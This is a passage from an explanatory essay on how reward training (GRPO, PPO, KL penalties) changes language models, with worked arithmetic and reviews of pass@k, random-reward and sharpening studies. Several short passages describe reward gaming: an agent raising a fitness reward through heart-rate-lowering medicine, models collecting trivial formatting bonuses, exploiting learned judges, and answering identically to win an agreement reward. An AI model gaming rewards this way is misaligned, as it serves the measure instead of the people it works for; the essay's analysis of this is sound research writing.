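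AlphaZero is a much larger example. The rules of chess fit in a short program, yet playing by them produced a large network containing strategy nobody had supplied. This complicates Li and colleagues' explanation of why verifiers help. A proof checker is also a short program, and its verdicts would give no information to an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rules of logic. They help a real model because it has not yet worked out which proofs will pass.

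Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, but Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. Computation also cannot supply facts that left no trace in the data. A model might derive a new theorem from known axioms, but someone has to test a new drug if nothing in the model's data bears on whether it works.

### Learning from the world's responses

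In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They imagine an agent trained only on the human thought of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. They write that an agent unable to do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

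Silver and Sutton see the same problem in rewards based on human judgement. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, an agent cannot learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people enjoyed the cake, how students did in an exam or how strong a new material is.

Li and colleagues' main example for language-based AI is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite systems that used automatic checks to find algorithms better than any that people had designed.

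These successes show that feedback can take a system beyond its human examples, but Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The model that combined two experts' facts went slightly beyond it. Their argument is strongest for facts that nobody has yet observed. AlphaProof is weak evidence for that case, because a proof checker gives fast, reliable answers that follow from known rules. Drug trials are slow, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the time real-world experiments take may limit how quickly agents that learn from them improve.

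Many tasks also lack a reliable check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, so developers use learned judges whose scores only approximate what people want. As feedback relies less on independent evidence, its errors become more likely to coincide, and models can exploit them. People still provide goals, initial data, tools and safety limits, even when they no longer judge each attempt.

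A reward that measures real consequences can still be gamed. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent helping someone get fit could receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. But some medicines lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so the agent could increase its reward without improving the person's fitness. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to correct a poorly chosen reward over time, though they accept that this does not guarantee the agent will do what people want.

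## How a training reward changes a model, and when it cannot

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward, use a verifier's scores to change a model's weights. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and it explains why reward training can make an occasional success reliable but did nothing for the model that always failed the star puzzle.

### One update, step by step

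A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For a maths problem with a known answer, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
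4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If r_i is the reward for answer i in a group of G answers, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to change the weights. Yang and colleagues write it as

∇J(θ) = E[A(q, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | q)]

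Here θ is the model's weights, J is the average reward, and π_θ(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The term ∇ log π_θ(a | q) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of answer a fastest. Multiplying by the advantage scales the step in that direction, and reverses it if the advantage is negative.

E is an average over questions and over the answers the model itself writes. An answer the model never writes contributes nothing to this average, which is why a reward can act only on what the model already produces (premise 2).

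Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the model reaches the right result after a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. This tends to even out over many answers, because pointless detours also appear in failed attempts.

An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses a second network to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this second network is usually about as large as the model, which makes training expensive. Its predictions are also unreliable for long reasoning, since the model may later revise what it has written. In the paper's comparison on a maths test, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO had its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is its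 lower cost.

Both methods limit how much one update can change the model. They divide each token's new probability by its old one, and give no further credit for improvements once this ratio leaves a set range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token that starts at 1% gets no extra credit for rising above 1.2% in that update, so large changes take many updates.

### One success in eight, or none

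Suppose one of the eight answers is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. Other results give these advantages:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
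| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a much stronger push than one success among many, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the lone success would have an advantage of only 0.875. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the division among GRPO's biases because it gives larger advantages to groups whose rewards vary little. It also explains that developers often use many more answers per question with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

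If all eight answers fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The difference is therefore 0 for every answer. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. The problem's contribution to the policy gradient is then

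0 × ∇ log π_θ(a₁ | q) + … + 0 × ∇ log π_θ(a₈ | q) = 0

The model does not even learn to avoid its wrong answers, because they all received the same reward. Other problems in the same batch may still change the weights, but the reward on this one does not.

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the advantages. With one success, the average becomes 1.25 and the standard deviation about 3.31, so the correct answer's advantage is (10 − 1.25) / 3.31, which is still +2.65. If the algorithm skipped the division, the larger reward would produce a larger update, much like a bigger step size. Scaling would still have no effect on a group of failures, because their rewards would all remain zero.

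But small differences between rewards can matter a great deal. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the verifier gives one of them 0.01 for neat formatting. That answer's advantage is again +2.65, the same as a correct answer would have received. When no attempt succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial bonus as much weight as a full success. This is useful if the bonus reflects real progress, as it did in the programming tasks where partial credit eventually led to full passes. Otherwise, the model still learns to collect the bonus, which is one way specification gaming can begin.

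### How often a success turns up

For a success rate p and independent answers, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. In groups of eight, that gives:

| Success rate per answer | Share of groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250 |

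*DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used training system that discards uninformative groups. The system keeps writing answers to new problems until every group in the batch has both correct and wrong answers. This let it reach the same performance in fewer training steps. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the hardest problems are most likely to produce only failures, so this approach concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder problems more attempts.

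*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of correct answers to hard problems, which improved accuracy over GRPO on seven maths benchmarks. This makes better use of rare correct answers, but the model still has to produce one before training can reinforce it.

If a model has some chance of producing an answer, it will eventually do so given enough attempts, but the number needed grows quickly as that chance falls. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 30,000 attempts. At 1 in a million, it requires about 3 million. Starting with hints or easier problems may require fewer attempts.

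Premise 1 is most convincing here, because earlier training largely determines the initial success rate. The DeepSeek-AI team similarly explains that its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reward training to select from.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. The penalty keeps training stable, and it also limits how much a reward can raise the probability of a rare answer. The algorithm then tries to maximise

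(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two models' answers are. It is the average of log(π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)) over answers from the trained model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, derive the best possible solution for this objective, a result also known from earlier work:

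π*(a | q) = π₀(a | q) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.2 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The factor for a correct answer is exp(1 / 0.2), or about 148, and the factor for a wrong one is 1. If the starting model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the new probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. If it gives the correct answer one time in a million, the new probability is about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

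In theory, stronger pressure would fix this. With β at 0.07, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer would rise to about 62%. Raising the reward would have the same effect in the formula, which uses the raw reward and depends only on the ratio of r to β. GRPO cancels out the reward's scale, which is why multiplying the reward by ten changed nothing in the example. A developer using GRPO would have to lower β instead.

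More seriously, the formula describes where training would end up if it could take every possible answer into account. A real training run has to sample the correct answer first. If the model gives that answer once in a million attempts, only about 1 in 125,000 groups of eight will contain it. Until one does, the algorithm has no success to reinforce, whatever the value of β.

The penalty also restrains the model less in practice than the formula suggests. The DeepSeek-AI team expected its model to change a lot over thousands of training steps, so it periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version. The penalty then applied only to changes since the last replacement. If each stage reached its optimum with β at 0.2, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer would rise to 0.015% after the first stage, 2.2% after the second and 77% after the third. Some developers leave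 out the penalty.

Under the formula, training also preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by algebra 9% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. As β approaches zero, algebra approaches 90% and geometry 10%. Training makes both methods more frequent but adds no third method, which is almost exactly what "sharpening" means. If β is exactly zero, however, any mixture of the two methods earns the same reward, so whether the model still uses geometry depends on chance and the details of the algorithm.

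Sharpening can make a model's answers more varied. If a model is wrong 90% of the time, an update that makes right and wrong answers equally likely spreads its answers more evenly. Wu and colleagues give this example in one version of their paper, but another version contains a supposed proof that such updates always reduce variety.

They also prove that the ideal update cannot lower pass@k for any number of attempts, because it never makes success on a problem less likely. This assumes that the model's answers to each problem can change independently. Comparisons of pass@k sometimes suggest that real models lose the ability to solve some problems during reward training. The formula alone would not explain such a loss. Possible causes include limited sampling and updates for one problem that interfere with another.

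### Whether a reward can reach an answer with zero probability

Wu and colleagues turn premise 2 into a theorem. They define a model's support as the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero, and conclude that

supp(π_θ) ⊆ supp(π₀)

The trained model can give only answers that were possible for the starting model. If the starting model gives a correct answer zero probability, it never writes that answer, so the answer is never rewarded and never contributes to the gradient. Its probability is therefore still zero after the first update, and the same reasoning applies to every later update. As the number of attempts k goes to infinity, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the starting model's.

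This argument has two weak points. The first is that language models give hardly any answer a probability of exactly zero. The last step in a language model is a function called softmax, which makes each token's probability proportional to e^s, where s is the network's score for that token. Since e^s is always positive, every token has some chance of appearing, and so does every sequence of tokens. If the support already contains every possible answer, the theorem is true but excludes nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax models have this property.

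A partial exception is that many programs choose only from the most likely tokens, for example those that together account for 95% of the probability, which reduces the chance of every other token to zero. Wu and colleagues used this setting in their tests. But the program that draws the tokens applies the cut-off, and further training can change which tokens fall inside it.

A positive probability may still be too small to matter. If a proof needs 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will write that exact proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In practice, therefore, the number of attempts developers can make limits training. Even a large test can miss rare successes. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A training run that makes many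 more attempts might well find a success.

They also offer a version of the theorem for limited sampling. It sets a threshold, ε, below which an answer is too rare to turn up, and concludes that training cannot raise an answer from below the threshold to above it. Penalising wrong answers does shift some probability to answers the model has not tried. But according to their proof, this multiplies the probability of any such answer by at most

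e^(2ηTK)

where η is the step size, T is the length of the answer in tokens and K is the number of updates.

Wu and colleagues treat this factor as negligible because a small enough ε would keep the result small. But ε has a fixed value in a real experiment, and the factor can be very large. With a step size of 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens and ten updates, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, so the limit hardly restricts what training can do. In another version of the paper, they accept that a reward can lift a rare correct answer above the threshold and make it accessible in practice.

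The second weak point, which applies to both versions of the theorem, is that the proof treats each answer's probability as a separate entry in a table. If the model never writes an answer, that answer's probability stays the same. But a neural network uses the same weights for every answer to every problem, so a reward on one problem can change the probabilities of answers to another, including answers the model has never written.

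Suppose a short problem takes one step that the model gets right 30% of the time, and a long problem takes eight such steps. If the steps are independent, the model solves the long problem with probability 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. Reward training on short problems might raise its accuracy on each step to 95%. The model would then solve the long problem with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, even if it had never received a reward on a long problem.

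Something like this may have happened in the star puzzle. How well this works depends on whether the long problem uses the same skill. The effect can also be harmful. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), training that concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers can raise pass@1 only by reducing the model's success on some problems.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, each result supplies on average

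H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 in 100 it is about 0.08 bits. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.0015 bits, so it takes roughly 680 attempts to get one bit. Most of those attempts merely confirm that the model usually fails. A success is much more informative, at about 13 bits, but it is also very rare.

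A worked solution can contain far more information than a reward. If the solution is 300 tokens long and the model would give each token a probability of one half, it supplies 300 bits, one per token. Many of those bits concern wording or the choice between equally good methods, so they do not all help the model solve problems. But the solution specifies every step, whereas a reward of 1 does not show which of the model's steps led to its success.

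This helps to explain why training on another model's solutions can teach things that training on a reward does not. But the extra information in a written solution is not always helpful. The DeepSeek-AI team found that solutions written by people often omit useful steps, such as checking an answer or reconsidering a method, so a model that copies them closely may have less opportunity to develop those habits. A reward carries little information, but it does indicate whether the answer works.

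*RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) studies how much of a method a model can learn from the final result alone. In its tasks, a model combines a sequence of symbols one at a time, using a fixed multiplication table. It writes an intermediate symbol at each step but earns a reward only if the last one is correct.

In the simplest task, the symbols are zeros and ones and the model has to work out whether the number of ones is odd. Guessing earns the reward half the time, but these successes may teach the model very little. Keeping the right running total at step three does not increase the reward if the model ignores that total at step four. The model has to get several steps working together before it earns more than it would by guessing.

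Rubin and Ringel proved that, for simple models with separate probabilities at each step and unrelated inputs, training cannot get trapped at a wrong solution that is better than all nearby ones. They found such traps when steps shared probabilities or inputs were related. Even without traps, training the simple models often stalled because many different strategies earned the same reward and nothing steered training from one to another. Encouraging the models to keep their probabilities spread out largely solved the stalling.

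They then trained a transformer from scratch on similar tasks, again rewarding only the last symbol. It failed when this encouragement was weak or moderate. With strong encouragement and a gradual increase in difficulty, it often learned to carry out every step perfectly. The network started with random weights, so it could not have learned the method from human text, which makes this a counterexample to the claim that rewards only bring out what earlier training supplied. The task was unusually favourable, though, because guessing at random among a few symbols often gives the right answer, which random tokens would almost never do when the task is to prove a theorem.

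## Comparing models before and after reward training

The most direct test of premise 2 is to give a model the same problems before and after reward training, with many attempts at each. In 2025, Yue and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The training used maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. They compared the versions on six maths benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran similar tests on programming and on maths problems with images.

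The trained models did better on a single attempt. But the starting models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest starting model's solve rate at 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve the first and has a better than 90% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

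Yue and colleagues found this pattern in individual problems. The starting model, which has 7 billion weights, solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model hadn't solved.

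The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to check whether the starting model had just been lucky. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they checked problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME, the starting model had a sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that the starting model could often solve such problems properly.

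Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. This suggests that pass@k can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve. It is less clear whether the result shows a limit on rewards in general, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained extensively with rewards.

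The losses were small at first and grew as training went on. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model on 821 maths problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved on 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first of these losses, 0.8 points, is only about seven problems. Reinforce++, one of the other five algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, ended slightly above the starting model, at 69.7%. More consistently, reward training added a great deal to the first column and almost nothing to the second. It also left most of the possible sharpening undone, since every algorithm's score on one attempt was still more than 40 points below the starting model's score on 256 attempts.

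### Which solutions disappear

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss when it tested Qwen2.5-32B on 300 maths problems before and after training with DAPO. The share of problems the model answered correctly in normal use rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 200 attempts fell from 96.0% to 82.7%, a loss of 40 problems. On a set of 150 problems, the trained model solved no more with 400 attempts than with 200.

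A smaller model trained with another recipe, SimpleRL, gained 12 points in normal use and lost only two reachable problems, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the training. In all four comparisons (two pairs of models on two sets of problems), the starting model had solved, within 200 attempts, every problem that the trained model newly answered. Training helped most on problems that the starting model already solved fairly often.

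Some of the improvement depended on the prompt format. When Li, Liu and colleagues gave the trained model the starting model's prompt instead of its own, it kept only 41% of its newly delivered answers on one set of problems and 50% on the other.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a solution where the loss occurs. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, for example, making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so they could see which ones a model had stopped finding. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

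In one training run on a 3-billion-weight model, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275. Over the same period, the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. This share also fell by about half on puzzles that the model could solve at both steps, so failures on harder puzzles don't fully explain the drop.

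Zhou and Li then measured the probability that each version of the model assigned to each token in valid solutions. Between steps 25 and 275, the probability of a typical token before the first operation fell by a factor of about 90, while that of a typical token after it fell by a factor of only 1.3. The model had largely stopped starting these solutions, but it could still finish them. When the researchers supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the share of attempts that reached a valid solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help at step 50, the share was only 11.3%, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions.

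The training method helps explain this. If an opening does slightly worse than the others early on, the model samples it less, which gives it fewer chances to earn a reward.

However, Zhou and Li measured the decline from step 50 rather than from the original model, because the original wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. Before any reward training, the model solved 22.8% of the puzzles within 256 attempts. This rose to 59.6% at step 50 and fell to 38.5% at step 275, so the trained model still solved more than the original. Much of the early rise may have come from learning the format. The run is therefore good evidence that solutions disappear during training, but not that training left the model worse off.

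Not all models lose variety during reward training. OLMo-3 7B had two stages of fine-tuning before its reward training. On six maths benchmarks, reward training raised its score on one attempt from 50.8% to 61.3% and its score on 64 attempts from 78.4% to 82.8%, while its opening calculations stayed almost as varied as before. A Qwen model of the same size went straight from text prediction to reward training, and its score on 64 attempts rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%.

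### A few different words

If a trained model differs from its starting model mainly at certain points in the text, changing the starting model's text at those points should reproduce most of the gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using 120 AIME problems. Reward training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the starting model write the answers, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, reproducing 90.5% of the gain.

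The trained model began its answers with "Alright". Making the starting model begin with this word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This increase was 35% of the gain from reward training.

In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. They still had large effects, because the starting model continued from each one. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. In one answer, the model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and the borrowed word "Wait" led it to consider whether it had counted anything twice. But a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right moment.

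The same study tested the simplest version of sharpening, in which the starting model already gives good answers a higher probability than bad ones and training only exaggerates the difference. If this version is right, exaggerating the difference directly should produce the same gain without any reward. A method called power sampling attempts this. If the starting model gives an answer probability p, power sampling aims to draw it with a probability proportional to p⁴, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

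Power sampling improved the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 2 points, compared with 13 for reward training. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall than choosing the most likely token at every step.

The argument might fail even if premise 2 holds. Suppose that before training, the model gives the correct answer to a hard problem 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 4% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 256 times as likely as the correct one, up from 4 times. A reward favours the correct answer even though it was less likely at first, so reward training must have used information about which answers were correct, and not just the model's own preferences. Premise 2 can still hold because the model sometimes gave the correct answer before training.

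One weakness of the test is that power sampling can only approximate its target, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer, and it worked poorly on long solutions. On AIME, 22.4% of its responses contained no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling. A better sampler might recover more of the gain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts on the AIME problems. "Combined" is the starting model with the borrowed tokens:

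| Attempts | Starting model | Trained model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found. But the combination of the two models solves more problems than the trained model. It also appears to solve more than the starting model, although that difference could be due to chance. Each combined attempt takes more computation because both models run at every step. The result suggests that the trained model had learned useful choices, but that its own pass@256 doesn't reflect their value because its attempts had also become less varied.

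### Random and faulty rewards

Reward training can improve some models even when the rewards are random and so carry no information about correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

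One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its score before reward training may also have understated its ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat format sharply reduces the accuracy of Qwen base models, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

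Another explanation is based on the limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is a ratio, so it holds back rare tokens, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards could therefore favour habits the model already had, and Qwen's habit of code-style reasoning happened to suit maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the effect is too small and that some other models also improve. Its own explanation is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

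In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid testing models on problems they had memorised. They applied reward training to copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its earlier training. All the copies had the same number of weights, so they differed only in the amount and kind of text they had learned from.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards improved the model's accuracy by more than about half a point. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. After the developers had trained the model on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture of text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

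That last result was unstable. It came from four of the eight runs, and across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A further experiment suggests that random rewards mostly strengthen a general way of answering. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

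These experiments support premise 1 in one respect, since earlier training determined how much the same rewards could achieve. A model's score before reward training predicted this poorly. Two copies that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. But at the end of pretraining, correct rewards improved scores about 18 times as much as random ones, which is hard to explain if the content of the reward barely matters.

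Small or faulty sets of training problems produce similar results. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32 points on MATH-500, about as much as it gained at the same stage of training with 2,048 problems. Llama-3.2-3B gained 11 points. The Qwen models also kept improving on maths and science when up to 70% of the answer key was wrong, while the Llama models performed worse once half of it was wrong.

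Rahman and colleagues link this difference to the models' reasoning. Llama quickly learned to answer the training problems correctly, but the steps it wrote often did not support its answers, which suggests it had memorised them. A Llama model trained on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned on worked reasoning could learn from eight problems or from a mostly wrong answer key. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning helped much less.

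Even the Qwen models needed a reward that was at least partly related to whether their answers were correct. When the reward was the model's own confidence, performance collapsed in every setting. With one temporary exception, rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only the Qwen models with extra maths training. In the exception, the reward worked until the model learned to give the same answer every time, which earns the full reward for agreement.

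### Random changes to the weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) improved models without calculating any updates. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to each copy's weights, and scored them on some training problems. They kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. For large enough models, this worked about as well as PPO and GRPO.

The method began to work well at around 1.5 billion weights. It failed with a 0.1-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and with networks that had not been trained on any text. Gan and Isola conclude that many slight changes to a large pretrained model would make it better at particular tasks, whereas few such changes would improve a small model. On some tasks, most of the random changes they tried improved accuracy. This may partly explain why random rewards can help, since even an update in an arbitrary direction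 has a fair chance of being useful.

The specialists were often better at fairly superficial things, such as formatting. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.0 points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points from problems it had previously got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain on the same test also came from formatting. The original model might have solved the problems behind the 12.3-point gain if it had made more attempts, so that gain isn't evidence that training let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

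Voting also matters a great deal, since the single best copy did much worse than the group of 50. It also improved the models trained with PPO and GRPO. Lžičař adds in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* that specialists can be common without being easy to find, and reports mixed results from a more restricted search on Countdown. Gan and Isola found that their own gains levelled off as they tried more copies, so going well beyond the original model may need a more directed method. Their results fit the view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but a reward is still needed to pick out the useful copies.

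### Doubts about pass@k

Much of the case for sharpening relies on pass@k results, which count a lucky guess as a success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The starting model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but picking at random from the 30 answers would solve about 99% of them within 128. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Some of a starting model's success at large k is probably luck, although models do not guess evenly. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly in at least a stated share of its attempts.

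Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude lucky guesses by counting a correct answer only if another language model approved the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

This depends on the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models are poor at finding the faulty step in a solution, especially a long one, and tend to accept reasoning that merely looks valid. If reward training makes solutions look more orderly, such a judge could favour the trained model even if its reasoning is no more valid. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, where the curves crossed too, because a program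 almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

The result can depend on the choice of k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because a model can succeed at larger values by guessing repeatedly. In the AIME comparison by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the trained model is well ahead of the starting model throughout that range, but the two are level at 256. A small k is reasonable for judging how useful a model is. Premise 2, however, is about what training could find to reinforce. A training run can sample far more than 32 answers, so a larger k is more relevant to that premise, as long as the problems are hard to guess.

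The pass@k comparisons also used modest models, none with more than 35 billion weights, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model beyond what it could do at the start. When they sampled 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8, the model's pass@128 improved but stayed below the starting model's. Several later studies with longer training or better-chosen problems report that training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

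Most users receive one answer. On AIME, the reward-trained model solved 19.8% of problems on its first try, about as many as the starting model solved within four tries (20.8%). But four tries help only if someone can tell which answer is right. In another comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, an OLMo base model solved 74.0% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, yet it answered only 12.7% correctly in normal use, and a majority vote among its attempts was right on 2.7%. After reward training, the share solved at least once fell to 60.7%, while accuracy rose to 25.3% in normal use and 30.0% by majority vote.

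## How reward training reaches problems that were out of reach

Several studies report that reward training enabled a model to solve problems it had previously failed dozens or hundreds of times. If they are right, the shrinking pass@k of some trained models results from how developers trained them, not from a general limit on rewards. The algorithm still needs correct answers to reinforce, so it matters where a model's first successes on such problems come from.

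### Making each step more reliable

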